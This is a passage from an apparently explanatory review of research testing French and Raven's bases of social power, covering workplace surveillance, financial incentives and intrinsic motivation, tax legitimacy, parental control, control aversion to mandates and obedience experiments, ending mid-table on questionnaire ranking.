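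Siegel and colleagues found that monitored workers engaged in slightly more counterproductive work behavior, which includes loafing, wasting the employer's resources and humiliating colleagues (a correlation of 0.09). They were also a little less satisfied (−0.10) and a little more stressed (0.11). Workers may take monitoring as a sign of distrust and retaliate against their employer. But the result for counterproductive behavior comes from only 11 samples, all but one of them from outside the laboratory, and it relies on what workers reported about themselves or each other. Companies with a lot of loafing may also be quicker to install monitoring software, which would produce the same correlation. The correlation is also small, accounting for less than 1 percent of the differences in counterproductive behavior between workers.

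Ravid, White and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Digital Surveillance of Workers*, at least for monitoring with no explicit purpose, which was not associated with any gain in performance. They also found that workers had more positive attitudes when organizations monitored them openly and less invasively.

*The Invisible Eye?*, a longitudinal study in *Personnel Psychology*, reports that employees did better on measures of call quality when less time passed between performance assessments. Everyone in that comparison was monitored to some degree, so the result concerns the frequency of monitoring, while Siegel and colleagues mostly compared monitoring with no monitoring. Frequent assessments also give supervisors more chances to tell employees what they are doing wrong, so the calls might improve because of this feedback rather than fear.

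French and Raven didn't predict that surveillance by itself would make people work harder, so the meta-analyses don't show that surveillance hardly matters or that they were wrong to emphasize it. If nothing happens to a worker who is slow, a camera that raises his chance of being noticed from 10 percent to 100 percent gives him nothing more to fear.

French and Raven also expected surveillance to matter to some people and not to others, a difference that an average can hide. In an office where half the staff work hard because they fear the boss and half because they like the job, new monitoring software might raise the output of the fearful half by 4 percent, while the other half take offense and do 4 percent less. The average change would be zero even though everyone had reacted. Trust in the employer could raise or lower that average.

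Performance targets come closer to a threat, since a worker who keeps missing them may face dismissal or compulsory training. Siegel and colleagues found almost no correlation between monitoring and performance, either with targets (−0.01) or without them (−0.02). If monitoring mattered mainly when backed by a threat, it should have raised output more where workers had targets. Where there were targets, monitoring was associated with clearly lower job satisfaction (−0.25). They mention an exception among airline captains, who cut their fuel consumption especially when they had to bring it down to a set limit. But employers also attach bonuses to targets, so this comparison mixes workers who fear dismissal with workers who want the money.

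Many of the tasks were also poor tests of obedience. In one experiment Siegel and colleagues discuss, undergraduates put wooden pegs in a box for five minutes. Participants with no job to lose had little reason to care whether they were monitored. Siegel and colleagues left out several studies on electronic monitoring of hand washing in hospitals because hand washing is a single, well-defined behavior and most jobs involve many. That made sense for a review of work in general, but a simple rule that people either follow or break would better test French and Raven's prediction, because it is clear what counts as compliance.

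Most monitoring studies also examine what happens when an employer starts to watch, whereas the prediction concerns people who already comply under a threat and then find that nobody can see them. Starting and stopping surveillance need not have equal and opposite effects. A worker who was already careful has little room to improve when the cameras arrive, but he could still become less careful if they disappeared.

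### A more direct test

A direct test would vary the threat and the surveillance separately, and compare coercion with another base of power. Suppose that 40 percent of a construction firm's workers wear their helmets. Researchers randomly assign its crews to two groups. They tell one group that anyone without a helmet will pay a $100 fine, and give the other a convincing explanation of how skull fractures happen, with no mention of a penalty. A supervisor checks all the crews every day for a month. By the end, 90 percent of the workers threatened with the fine and 80 percent of those given the explanation are wearing helmets.

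In the second month, the researchers draw lots again within each group. Some crews go on as before. Others learn that nobody will check on them that month, although all the rules still apply. Some of the crews under the fine learn instead that the firm has abolished it but that the daily checks will continue. If French and Raven are right, the share of workers wearing helmets in the second month should look something like this:

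| Second month | Crews under the fine | Crews that heard the explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing changes | 90% | 80% |
| Checks stop, rules stay | 45% | 80% |
| Fine ends, checks stay | 45% | Does not apply |

The fine would have raised helmet wearing by 50 percentage points, 45 of which depended on the checks. The prediction is that helmet wearing will fall much more among the fined crews than among the others when the checks stop. If it fell by the same amount in both groups, informational power would also depend on surveillance. If it fell in neither, the fine would have had a lasting effect, perhaps by forming a habit.

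The crews that are still inspected but no longer face a fine would show whether being watched has an effect of its own. If most of these workers kept their helmets on, they might be avoiding embarrassment in front of the supervisor, which would be personal coercion, or they might just be used to wearing them. Workplace monitoring studies can't separate these possibilities because they seldom establish what workers think will happen to them.

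Another group of crews could face a fine of only $5. The toy experiments suggest that, if this were just enough to make the workers wear helmets, they would be more likely than those facing the $100 fine to keep wearing them after the checks stopped. French and Raven's formula does not predict this.

The researchers would have to ask workers how likely they thought a fine was, because the theory depends on the target's expectations. French and Raven would still consider a crew that suspected a hidden camera to be under surveillance. Counting helmets during the unchecked month would also be hard, because someone would have to do it secretly, shortly after the firm had assured the workers that nobody was looking. The workers might not believe the next such promise.

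## Reward and what remains when it stops

French and Raven expected rewarded change to depend on surveillance for the same reason as coerced change. A worker who gets $5 for each day his supervisor sees him in his helmet has no more reason to wear it when she is away than a worker who faces a $5 fine. Surveillance is usually easier with a reward, though, because a worker who has earned a bonus will bring the supervisor the evidence, while one who has broken a rule wants to stay out of her sight. French and Raven also expected rewards to provoke less resistance and more liking than threats. Someone who turns down an offer is no worse off than before, but someone who defies a threat may suffer for it and so gains by hiding, leaving or fighting back. Unless that liking replaces the reward as the reason to comply, their theory implies that people will go back to their old ways when the payments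 stop.

### After the last payment

Programs that pay people to quit smoking, lose weight or exercise are a good test of this prediction, because the payments end on a known date. *Personal financial incentives for changing habitual health-related behaviors* (Mantzari, Vogt and colleagues, 2015) pooled 34 randomized trials with 10,585 adults. It measured time from the last payment as well as from the start of the program. Earlier reviews had mostly measured from the start, but in some trials the last payment came at the final check, so participants who seemed to have changed for good still had money to gain.

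Two to three months after that payment, people in the paid groups still had about twice the odds of meeting their health target (odds ratio 2.11, confidence interval 1.21 to 3.67). If 10 in 100 unpaid people met the target, about 19 in 100 paid people would. Beyond three months, the paid groups did not do significantly better than the unpaid groups, but few trials followed people that long, so a small lasting effect could have gone undetected. Between three and six months, two of the nine comparisons still clearly favored payment, and both came from large trials with large rewards.

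Smoking was the only behavior for which the gains outlasted the money, and Notley, Gentry and colleagues (2025), in *Incentives for smoking cessation*, found more lasting gains than Mantzari and colleagues had. They excluded trials that were still offering money at the final check, leaving 32 trials with about 15,000 smokers. People in the paid groups were still 1.46 times as likely to have quit, but the absolute gain is modest, since about 10 in 100 smokers quit with payment and about 7 in 100 without it. Notley and colleagues suggest that the effect lasts at least six months after payments end. But they required only that trials follow people for six months from the start of the program, so some smokers may have had their final check well under six months after their last payment.

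Smoking may be a special case because people who join a program to quit often want to quit already, and the craving is worst in the early weeks. If money gets a smoker through those weeks, abstaining becomes easier. This route to lasting change differs from the one French and Raven had in mind because the smoker doesn't need to like whoever paid him.

In the toy experiments, the weakest threat that worked left the most lasting change. If rewards worked the same way, small payments in the smoking trials should have more lasting effects than large ones. Notley and colleagues found no significant link between quitting and the total on offer, which ranged from $45 to $1,185 in trials that didn't rely on participants' own deposits. They call the comparison crude because the value of $50 varies from place to place.

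Results for weight and exercise are less consistent. *Enhancing Weight Loss Programs*, a meta-analysis, found a small effect on weight while payments lasted and none afterwards, though few studies had followed up. In *Boosting Physical Activity Among Individuals With Low Engagement Through Double-Point Incentives*, a phone-based program doubled its reward points for a week, and 3,835 inactive users became more active, but half of them relapsed within three weeks. However, *The impact of financial incentives on physical activity for employees*, a review of workplace programs, describes a scheme that paid $10 per gym visit for eight weeks. At a later follow-up, the share exercising there at least once a week was still higher than in the unpaid group, by 3.6 percentage points among previous non-members and 9.3 points among previous members.

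The largest of these studies also found that people kept up much of their activity. *Reduction of Financial Health Incentives and Changes in Physical Activity* (Spilsbury, Wilk and colleagues, 2023) followed 584,760 people whose program cut back its payments after more than a year. Their activity fell, but by too little to matter for their health. They had had longer to form a habit than people rewarded for only a week. The researchers concluded that less frequent and cheaper rewards may be enough to maintain activity, which is a weaker claim than saying people need no reward.

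Lipman, de Buisonjé and van der Swaluw (2026), in *Promoting healthy behaviour with financial incentives*, read the research much as Mantzari and colleagues did, writing that effects typically decline three months after payments stop and that evidence of lasting change is sporadic. They suggest using payments where a short-lived change is enough. Vaccination can't be undone, for example, and a woman who stops smoking during pregnancy protects her baby even if she starts again later. For habits that have to last, they suggest fading payments out gradually or paying only some of the time. In one study they cite, people kept going to the gym longer after irregular payments than after a fixed payment for every visit, possibly because people used to unpaid visits take longer to notice that the money has stopped.

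The effect of a reward depends heavily on what the influencer can observe, as payments to doctors show. In 2004, Britain's National Health Service began paying family doctors to meet targets for care. *Effect of UK Quality and Outcomes Framework pay-for-performance programme*, a review of the scheme, notes that measured quality often worsens when such payments end, but that it is hard to tell whether doctors are giving worse care or just keeping poorer records. A doctor paid for recording blood pressure checks has less reason to record them when the money stops, and if she still does the checks, the reward had changed only her paperwork.

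### When people do less than before

When a reward ends, the behavior it encouraged can return to its original level or fall below it. Suppose a bonus raises helmet wearing on a building site from 40 percent of workers to 90 percent. If the figure returns to 40 percent when the bonus ends, the whole increase of 50 points depended on the influencer, by French and Raven's measure of dependence. If it drops to 25 percent, the dependence is 65 points, more than the bonus had added. In their factory example, the worker whose output falls furthest only returns to his original 100 pieces.

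A drop to 25 percent would suggest that the bonus had weakened a reason some workers already had for wearing their helmets. Psychologists call this the undermining effect, and most research on it concerns intrinsic motivation, the wish to do something for its own sake. *Negative Effects of Extrinsic Rewards on Intrinsic Motivation* (Fang, Gerhart and Ledford, 2013) describes an early demonstration by the psychologist Edward Deci in 1971. Deci had college students assemble puzzle cubes for an hour on each of three days. In the middle of each session, he left them alone for eight minutes, free to continue with the puzzle or read magazines. One group earned $1 per puzzle on the second day only. During the free minutes, these students played with the puzzle more than an unpaid group did on the second day, but less than the unpaid group did on the third.

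*A Meta-Analytic Review of Experiments Examining the Effects of Extrinsic Rewards* (Deci, Koestner and Ryan, 1999) pooled 128 experiments on tasks that people found at least moderately interesting. The main measure was free choice, usually the time people spent on the task after the reward had ended and they could do something else. This is a good measure for testing French and Raven's theory because it records what people do without a reward, when they typically believe they are not under the experimenter's surveillance.

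| What people received | Effect on free choice (d) | 95% confidence interval | Studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| A reward for working on the task | −0.40 | −0.48 to −0.32 | 55 |
| A reward for completing it | −0.36 | −0.50 to −0.22 | 20 |
| A reward for doing it well | −0.28 | −0.38 to −0.18 | 32 |
| A reward that didn't require doing the task | −0.14 | −0.39 to 0.11 | 7 |
| A reward they hadn't expected | 0.01 | −0.20 to 0.22 | 9 |
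| Positive feedback | 0.33 | 0.18 to 0.43 | 21 |

A d of −0.40 means that the average person who had earned a reward for working on the task later spent less time on it than about two-thirds of people who had never been rewarded. In children, the effect of expected rewards was no weaker when researchers waited more than a week to test it (−0.53, against −0.40 immediately afterwards). Few researchers had run delayed tests with adults. Tangible rewards as a whole had a much smaller effect on self-reported interest in the task (−0.07). Deci and colleagues put more trust in behavior, partly because people may confuse enjoying the reward with enjoying the task.

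They explain these results by people's need to feel in charge of what they do and their need to feel good at it. A reward weakens people's interest when they experience it as control and strengthens it when it shows them they are doing well. Praise can have either effect. In a handful of experiments, telling people how well they had done raised their interest, but adding that they had done "just as you should" lowered it below that of people who heard nothing. Rewards did the most harm when people could see that a better performance would have earned them more (−0.88, excluding one outlying study). Such a reward is both an attempt to control people and a sign that they did badly.

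Another explanation, the overjustification effect, resembles the self-perception account of the toy experiments. A child who draws for a prize concludes that the prize is his reason for drawing, and stops when there is no prize.

Both explanations assume that people already have a motive that the reward can weaken. In 11 experiments that used an interesting task and a dull one, rewards reduced free choice on the interesting task (−0.68) but had no significant effect on the dull one (0.18). This probably explains why paid health behaviors tend to return to their old level after payment stops rather than fall below it. Few people enjoy injections, and the psychiatric patients Priebe and colleagues studied returned to roughly their original adherence.

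French and Raven expected coercion to make people dislike the required conduct, and the undermining experiments suggest that rewards can have a similar effect. The researchers measured interest in the task, so the experiments don't show that people came to dislike whoever gave the reward. Reward may therefore still differ from coercion in its effect on that relationship.

### The dispute over pay for performance

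Cameron and Pierce dispute that rewards do this much harm. In *The Debate About Rewards and Intrinsic Motivation* (1996), they defended their earlier meta-analysis of about 100 studies, which had found harm only under restricted conditions, "circumstances that are easily avoided". They had advised teachers that there was no reason to resist using incentives.

Deci and colleagues carried out their 1999 review partly in response to Cameron and Pierce's analysis. *Extrinsic Rewards and Intrinsic Motivation in Education* (2001) lists what Deci, Koestner and Ryan consider its errors. It combined dull tasks with interesting ones, included some measurements taken while the reward was still on offer, sometimes used the wrong comparison group, and discarded about 20 percent of the results as outliers, compared with about 4 percent in their own. When Deci and colleagues added dull tasks to their own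 data, the effect of tangible rewards on free choice shrank only slightly, from −0.34 to −0.30.

Cameron, Banko and Pierce (2001) then published a new analysis, *Pervasive negative effects of rewards on intrinsic motivation: The myth continues*, and the two sides came closer than their titles suggest. Like Deci and colleagues, Cameron's group found that praise helps. They found that rewards did harm on interesting tasks when they were tangible, expected and only loosely tied to performance. Both sides would therefore predict that a child who gets sweets just for drawing will draw less afterwards. On dull tasks, Cameron's group found that rewards increased free choice, while Deci and colleagues found no reliable effect.

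The main disagreement is about rewards for doing well, which Cameron and colleagues found to be harmless or helpful. Eisenberger, Pierce and Cameron offered a reason in *Effects of reward on intrinsic motivation* (1999). A reward for meeting a vague or minimal standard suggests that the task is trivial, while a reward for meeting a specific, high standard suggests that it matters. In their analysis, rewards for outperforming other people increased both free choice and interest.

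Deci, Ryan and Koestner (1999), in *The undermining effect is a reality after all*, replied that only one of these new findings was reliable, and that it rested on six studies. The finding was that people who know they will be judged by a high standard are more motivated if they get a reward than if they don't. One experiment in the 1999 review suggests why. Students who earned a reward for a high score later showed more interest than students who heard the same praise after expecting an evaluation, but no more than students who heard the praise without expecting one. The reward seems to have offset the loss of interest caused by expecting to be judged.

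The answer may also depend on whether everyone gets the full reward. The harm was small (−0.15) when everyone received the maximum and far larger when people received less. Most real bonus schemes pay some people less than others, so an average across experiments in which everyone succeeds will make such schemes look safer than they are. In *The pervasive negative effects of rewards on intrinsic motivation*, Deci, Ryan and Koestner (2001) likewise object that Cameron's advice to schools does not reflect real conditions.

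Doubts about realism apply to the undermining experiments too. *When Do Financial Incentives Reduce Intrinsic Motivation?* points out that virtually all of them used simple tasks such as puzzles or drawing, often with children. *Reward Prediction-Error Fidelity* cites a later review of 65 data sets from people with intellectual and developmental disabilities, in which the average undermining effect did not differ from zero.

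Unlike children given puzzles, employees expect to be paid. Fang and colleagues describe a study, which two of them worked on, of white-collar staff at eight Taiwanese companies. Where pay depended more on individual performance, employees were more interested in their work, by 0.38 standard deviations for each standard deviation of performance pay. They also felt more competent and more in control, and Deci's own theory says rewards can help by producing these feelings.

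But the study didn't follow employees after a bonus ended, which is when undermining would show. It also found signs that people who like performance pay seek out companies that offer it, whereas experiments assign people to a reward whether or not it suits them. The Taiwanese result may therefore be a poor guide for a company that introduces bonuses for existing staff, many of whom took the job before it offered any.

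## How legitimacy, trust and shared purpose change compliance

A worker may take a bonus from one manager as a compliment and the same bonus from another as an attempt to control him. French and Raven expected a threat to provoke less resistance when the person threatened accepts the other's right to punish, so the average effect of coercion may hide large differences between the people who use it. Researchers have tested versions of this idea in studies of tax offices, parents and governments. Some psychologists who study obedience go further and argue that people who seem to be following orders are often serving a purpose they share.

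### Strict tax offices and legitimate ones

A tax office can punish people severely but can audit only some of them, so it relies heavily on people who would pay anyway. Hofmann and colleagues asked 121 taxpayers to imagine living in a fictitious country, Tovland, and gave each one of four descriptions of its tax office. The office was either strict or lenient toward evaders, and either high or low in legitimacy. The high-legitimacy office had competent staff, explained its audits openly, made allowances for small errors and served a properly elected government. The low-legitimacy office served an irregularly elected government and had staff whose competence people doubted. Participants then rated, from 1 to 6, how much they agreed with statements about whether they would pay and why.

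| Average rating (1 to 6) | Low legitimacy, lenient | Low legitimacy, strict | High legitimacy, lenient | High legitimacy, strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enforced compliance (paying under pressure) | 3.30 | 4.43 | 2.81 | 4.16 |
| Voluntary cooperation (paying willingly) | 3.14 | 3.34 | 4.17 | 4.39 |
| Intention to pay | 3.71 | 3.95 | 4.90 | 5.15 |
| Hostile relations with the office | 4.09 | 4.52 | 2.27 | 2.44 |

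Strictness made people feel more pressure to pay under both kinds of office, but it did not significantly affect how willingly they would pay or how much they intended to pay. Legitimacy raised both willingness and intended payment, and did not significantly change how much pressure people felt. It raised intended payment by about 1.2 points, nearly five times the difference that strictness made.

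Strictness also did less damage than the tax researchers had expected. In *Tax authorities' interaction with taxpayers*, Gangl, Hofmann and Kirchler (2015) had argued that strict controls signal distrust and make people calculate what they could gain by cheating, which destroys the unthinking trust some taxpayers have in the authorities. In Tovland, strictness did not significantly reduce this trust or make relations more hostile. But such trust grows over years of dealing with an office, and the participants had only just read about this one.

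The experiment gives only mixed support to the idea that the effect of coercion depends on who uses it. Strictness raised intended payment by 0.24 points when legitimacy was low and by 0.25 points when it was high. Hofmann and colleagues suggest that people see a strict and legitimate office as an expert that protects honest taxpayers from cheats. If so, strictness should have raised intended payment more when legitimacy was high. But only about 30 people read each description, so the study could easily have missed a difference of half a point.

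Legitimacy affected how coercive people thought the office was. They rated the lenient office as much more coercive when its legitimacy was low (4.30) than when it was high (3.28), although both descriptions promised only light penalties. People may feel threatened by an office they don't respect even when its penalties are light.

The study may also have understated the effect of strictness. In an earlier experiment by the same researchers, 62 taxpayers imagined a change of government that made the tax office either stricter or more lenient. Intended payment was 0.75 points higher after a change to strictness and 0.94 points lower after a change to leniency. Those participants knew only the office's penalties and rewards, and they could compare two versions of it, so its strictness probably stood out more.

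All the participants were acquaintances of university members, and they reported what they would do in an imaginary country. Legitimacy mixed expertise and information with the right to collect taxes, just as strictness mixed rewards with penalties. Participants might have been just as willing to pay a helpful, competent tax office that served a government whose election was doubtful. The experiment therefore shows that people prefer to cooperate with a good tax office, but it can't show how much of this preference comes from legitimate power in French and Raven's sense.

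Gangl and colleagues analyzed what 690 taxpayers in Austria, Finland and Hungary said about their real tax offices. Finns and Hungarians who saw their office as more coercive trusted it less, as the theory predicts, but Austrians who saw it as more coercive trusted it more. The researchers suggest that people can see coercive power as either a threat or a safeguard. It isn't clear why Austrians in particular would see a safeguard, since they rated their office about as coercive as Finns rated theirs, and trusted it less on average. The direction of cause is also uncertain, because people who already distrust an office may be quicker to call it coercive.

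The survey distinguished two kinds of willing taxpayer. Some said they pay because the tax office will probably cooperate with them in return, which the researchers call voluntary cooperation. Others said they feel a moral obligation to pay. Moral obligation had a correlation of 0.27 with the intention to pay in full, while voluntary cooperation had almost none (0.07). Paying because of audits had a slightly negative correlation (−0.09). Moral obligation is the closest to Kelman's internalization. Voluntary cooperation still depends on what the influencer does, and may not last if the office becomes rude or slow. These correlations are all weak, perhaps because nearly everyone said they intended to pay, with an average answer above 6 out of 7 in all three countries.

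Gangl and colleagues also cite a meta-analysis of studies from 18 societies, which found that punishment increased cooperation more where general trust was high. This is more direct evidence that the effect of coercion varies with trust, because the studies measured what people did.

### Parents whom children trust

Leijten and colleagues suggested that time-out works because children want to regain contact with their parents. If coercion works through the relationship in this way, its long-term effects may depend on how the child sees the parent. Herbert, Kim and Kochanska (2025), in *Children's representations of parents account for multifinality in outcomes of parental control*, tested this in two groups of families in the American Midwest.

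The first group had 102 families. When the children were four and a half, observers watched each parent get the child to tidy up toys and leave some attractive objects alone, and scored the parent's power assertion, or how forcefully the parent exercised control. At age 8, the children answered questions about how much they could trust and rely on each parent. At 10 and 12, the researchers measured how well the children had taken on what adults wanted to teach them by combining the children's reports of their own values, the parents' reports of how helpful the children were, and observers' ratings of how the children responded to the parent.

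Among children with a less positive view of a parent, those whose parent had been more forceful did worse on this combined measure. The parent's forcefulness made no detectable difference among children with a more positive view. The pattern was the same for mothers and fathers.

The second group had 200 families, and the researchers took all the main measurements when the children were four and a half. Two of these measurements recorded what children did while alone, which is close to French and Raven's question about surveillance. Each child spent eight minutes alone beside a shelf of attractive objects that the parent had forbidden them to touch, and three minutes alone with a guessing game they could win only by breaking the rules. To learn how the children saw their parents, an experimenter used dolls to begin a story in which, for example, a child ignores a parent's warning about hot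 food and gets hurt. Each child in the study then showed what happened next.

Again, a mother's forcefulness went with worse behavior only among children who portrayed her less positively. The behavior measure was a combined score that also included how children responded to their mother when she was present. Children of more forceful fathers touched the forbidden objects more, regardless of how they viewed their fathers.

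Herbert and colleagues think that children who trust a parent take firm control as well meant, while children who don't may take even mild control as hostile. This fits French and Raven's decision to define power from the target's point of view, since the same words and tone can be different kinds of influence for two children. The pattern appeared in both groups for mothers, which is notable because, as Herbert and colleagues point out, only 8 of 37 conditional effects like this held up in a large project to repeat psychology studies.

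The results cover a narrow range of parents, however. Most were gentle, and even the less trusting children had fairly good opinions of them. In the first group, a child whose view of his mother was one standard deviation below average still gave her about 46 points out of 60. The findings therefore reveal little about harsh punishment by a trusted parent. Firmness did no detectable harm when the child trusted the parent, but the findings don't show that it helped. Difficult children may also provoke more forceful parenting. To allow for this, the researchers took into account how easily each child in the second group had become angry as a baby, but children can be difficult in other ways.

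### Agreeing with a rule and being made to follow it

Adults may be happy to do something until a government makes them do it, a reaction economists call control aversion. Schmelz (2020), in *Enforcement may crowd out voluntary support for COVID-19 policies*, measured it among 4,799 Germans early in the pandemic. She asked about five measures, including masks, vaccination and a contact-tracing app. For each one, people said how far they agreed to follow it if the government strongly recommended it but left it voluntary, and if the government made it compulsory and checked. She asked about agreement rather than obedience because people can obey a law they resent. In Kelman's terms, she wanted to know how much acceptance would accompany their compliance.

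The app provoked the strongest reaction. The share of people who fully agreed to use it fell from 36 percent if it was voluntary to 18 percent if it was compulsory, while the share who rejected it outright rose from 22 to 41 percent. Opinion on masks and limits on travel hardly changed on average, because enforcement put off some people and won over others. Those it won over may have been willing to make a sacrifice only if everyone else had to make it too.

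People who distrusted the government were more averse to control on all five measures. People who trusted their fellow citizens were also more averse to it, perhaps because they thought enforcement unnecessary and took it as a sign that the government distrusted them. Trusting people may still cooperate under a threat they dislike. That would reconcile Schmelz's findings, which concern attitudes, with the meta-analysis in which punishment promoted cooperation best where general trust was high.

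Within six weeks of Germany launching the app as a voluntary measure, people had downloaded it onto about 37 percent of compatible phones, almost exactly the share who had fully agreed to use it. This suggests that people answered the question about voluntary use honestly. No such check exists for their answers about compulsory use.

Schmelz and Bowles (2022), in *Opposition to voluntary and mandated COVID-19 vaccination as a dynamic process*, surveyed the same 2,018 Germans three times in 2020 and 2021. Only 3.3 percent opposed voluntary vaccination every time, but 16.5 percent opposed compulsory vaccination every time. Three-quarters of those who always opposed compulsory vaccination had been willing to have the vaccine voluntarily in at least one survey. People were more likely to drop their opposition if they trusted public institutions, came to trust them more, or became more convinced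 that the vaccine worked.

Trust seems to matter less when a rule intrudes more on people's lives. In *An empirically based dynamic approach to sustainable climate policy design*, Schmelz and Bowles (2026) asked 3,306 Germans the same pair of questions about climate measures, such as keeping cars out of city centers or eating less meat. The average drop in agreement when a measure was compulsory rather than voluntary, which they call the "cost of control", was 52 percent greater for climate measures than for Covid measures. For example, 43 percent fully agreed to keep their living room at or below 21°C if this was voluntary, but only 15 percent if it was compulsory.

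Schmelz told Mother Jones (2026) that she hadn't expected such extreme opposition, and that trust in leaders can soften it. But in the survey, trust in public institutions had only a modest effect, and only on some policies. It made no difference to control aversion on meat or home heating. The feeling that a compulsory rule "restricts my freedom" was the best predictor on every climate measure.

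Beliefs about whether a rule works often mattered more than trust. Among people convinced that masks and travel limits were effective, enforcement increased agreement. A government might gain more from explaining a rule well, which is informational power, than from asking people to trust it. But Schmelz and Bowles warn that people's opinion of a rule may instead shape their belief about whether it works. For example, a keen driver who hates the idea of a car ban may prefer to believe that car bans do nothing for the climate.

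They also varied the survey's wording to try to change people's reactions. Some respondents read that enforcement would stop others from taking advantage of them, and some read that limiting emissions was a shared moral duty. Neither message made any real difference. But a sentence in a questionnaire is a weak test of shared purpose, since people are unlikely to adopt a purpose just because a survey mentions it.

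Behavior during the pandemic mostly suggests that compulsory rules do not reduce compliance, despite what these surveys might lead one to expect. According to *State COVID-19 Vaccine Mandates and Uptake Among Health Care Workers*, vaccination among health workers rose by 3 to 6 percentage points after American states made it compulsory, though at least 84 percent were already vaccinated. Another study found that states with mandates later had lower uptake of boosters and flu vaccines, which would suggest a lasting backlash. But Fitzgerald (2024), in *US states that mandated COVID-19 vaccination see higher, not lower, take-up*, showed that this analysis had a basic flaw because it held constant each state's Covid vaccination rate, which the mandates may themselves have changed. He found higher uptake in the states with mandates.

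Damage is easier to find in people's stated attitudes and intentions. Sprengholz, Felgendreff and colleagues (2021), in *Vaccination policy reactance*, report from surveys and experiments in Germany and the United States that resentment of a vaccine mandate can reduce people's intention to get a flu vaccine or take other precautions. *Do COVID-19 Vaccination Policies Backfire?*, a review, concludes that mandates consistently raised vaccination but were not enough to persuade hesitant people. Kelman would have called this compliance, in his narrow sense. It may be all a government needs for a vaccine, because a clinic can record each dose, but it is much less useful for limits on private gatherings, which officials can seldom check.

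### Orders and appeals to science

Milgram's obedience experiments seem to demonstrate legitimate power. When volunteers hesitated to give the shocks, the experimenter had four phrases to urge them on. The first three were "Please continue", "The experiment requires that you continue" and "It is absolutely essential that you continue". The fourth was an order, "You have no other choice, you must go on". When the psychologist Jerry Burger repeated the experiment decades later, 64 percent of people continued after the first phrase, 46 percent after the second, 10 percent after the third and none after the order.

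Everyone who heard the order in Burger's study had already resisted three milder phrases, so his figures don't prove that orders fail. Haslam, Reicher and Birney (2014), in *Nothing by mere authority*, avoided this problem by giving each person only one phrase. They replaced the shocks with an online task in which 100 British volunteers looked at up to 30 pictures of groups and chose one of five insulting words for each. The pictures began with the Ku Klux Klan and ended with a family walking in a park, so the task became steadily more unpleasant. After every choice, the volunteer saw the phrase again, with one button to continue and another to stop.

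| Phrase | Average point reached (out of 30 pictures) | Reached the last picture |
|---|---|---|
| Please continue | 21.7 | 24% |
| The experiment requires that you continue | 26.9 | 64% |
| It is absolutely essential that you continue | 23.0 | 56% |
| You have no other choice, you must continue | 19.5 | 44% |

People went significantly further in response to the appeal to the experiment than to the order or the polite request. Haslam and colleagues call this "engaged followership" and argue that people carry on with an unpleasant task because they identify with the scientific project behind it. They also conclude that people don't naturally obey orders.

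The evidence for the appeal to science is stronger than the evidence against orders. People given the order stopped slightly earlier, on average, than those given the polite request, but more of them reached the last picture, and neither difference was significant. The order also told people they had no choice, which was plainly untrue, since there was a stop button beneath it. Someone with real authority seldom needs to say this, and saying it may have made volunteers notice that they did have a choice.

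It is also unclear why the appeal to science worked. Before the experiment, 25 other people had classified the four phrases. When more of them thought a phrase referred to the needs of science, more of them also thought it gave a justification for continuing, and the two measures matched perfectly across the four phrases. Volunteers may therefore have responded to science in particular, or to being given any reason at all.

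At the end of the study, 68 of the 100 volunteers answered questions about it. On a scale from 1 to 7, they identified strongly with psychological science (5.41) and fairly strongly with the study's supposed goals (4.96), but not with the researchers who ran it (3.02). This is an unusual kind of referent power, since the volunteers seem to have felt little attachment to the people giving the instructions. Haslam and colleagues argue that people can follow a leader they dislike as a representative of a group they belong to.

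French and Raven would have accepted this as referent power, because they allowed for identification with a group. But the volunteers may instead have valued what the study was trying to find out, which would be internalization. The two explanations predict different behavior once a volunteer learns that the insults are scientifically worthless. A volunteer who cares about the findings would have no reason to go on, while one who wants to be on the side of science might continue as long as the scientists asked.

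The study provides better evidence about bare commands than about legitimate power as a whole. A volunteer told that the experiment requires something may feel bound by having agreed to take part, which would also be legitimate power. The study also left out much of what made Milgram's laboratory hard to leave. *Becoming a teacher can reduce obedience compared to being solely an examiner* lists other explanations of his results, including a social norm against openly defying authority and the tendency to continue something one has begun. An anonymous volunteer at home has no experimenter to defy face to face, so the online task can't show how much this norm contributed to obedience in the laboratory.

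*Engaged followership and toxic science*, a later paper reporting four online studies, concludes more cautiously that obedience depended "at least partly" on how participants saw the cause they thought they were advancing. Sixty-one percent of participants completed a task of this kind.

### Willing compliance with harmful ends

Voluntary cooperation is usually better than enforced compliance for a tax office, but any base of power can serve a bad purpose. If people comply more willingly because they share the influencer's purpose, they may also do more harm when that purpose is harmful.

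In *Contesting the "Nature" Of Conformity*, Haslam and Reicher (2012) describe a study in which they randomly assigned men to be guards or prisoners in a specially built prison. The guards had the authority of their position, but neither group automatically played its role. Early on, the prisoners came to identify with one another, successfully challenged the guards and set up a more equal system. Some participants became dissatisfied with it, formed a highly committed group and planned a new hierarchy much harsher than the first. Identifying with a group helped the prisoners to resist authority and later helped the dissatisfied participants to plan a tyranny.

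*Shock Treatment* makes a similar argument about Adolf Eichmann, the Nazi official who organized the deportation of Jews to extermination camps. Recent studies of Eichmann and other Nazi functionaries describe people who knew what they were doing, believed in it and thought creatively about how to do it. The philosopher Hannah Arendt had earlier portrayed Eichmann as an ordinary bureaucrat, absorbed in keeping the trains on time, but his prosecutor said that he had worked with "extraordinary zeal and initiative". These few cases don't establish how common such belief was, and fear or ambition may have driven other officials. But coercion alone doesn't easily explain zeal, since a frightened official has reason to do only what his superiors can check.

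If French and Raven are right that change through identification doesn't depend on surveillance, believers in a harmful organization will carry on without supervision. Stopping them would mean changing how they see the cause or whom they identify with. Milgram's experiments hint at how this can happen. Haslam and colleagues cite a meta-analysis that found volunteers tended to break off at the point where the person receiving the shocks began to protest aloud.

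## Workplace studies and their measurement problems

Few laboratory experiments involve the lasting relations that French and Raven had in mind, so researchers often studied the bases in workplaces, where they could ask workers why they did what their supervisors wanted. In much of the early research, a questionnaire described each base in a single sentence, and workers ranked the sentences by importance.

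In 1985, Podsakoff and Schriesheim reviewed 25 years of field research on the bases and found serious faults in much of it. *The Development and Validation of a Scale Measuring Global Social Power* (Nesler, Quigley and colleagues, 1999) summarizes their objections. The single sentence used to measure a base often captured it badly or only in part. Workers might also choose answers that made them look good, since few people like to say they work hard out of fear. Ranking the sentences could make it seem that a stronger role for one base meant a weaker role for another, even when it didn't.

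### What ranking does to the numbers

Suppose a worker on a building site could report exactly how strongly each base moves him, from 0 to 10. One day his supervisor repairs a crane that had defeated everyone else. He now thinks more of her expertise, and nothing else changes. A questionnaire that gives 5 points to the reason he ranks first and 1 point to the last would record this:

| Base | Strength before | Strength after | Points before | Points after |
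|---|---|---|---|---|
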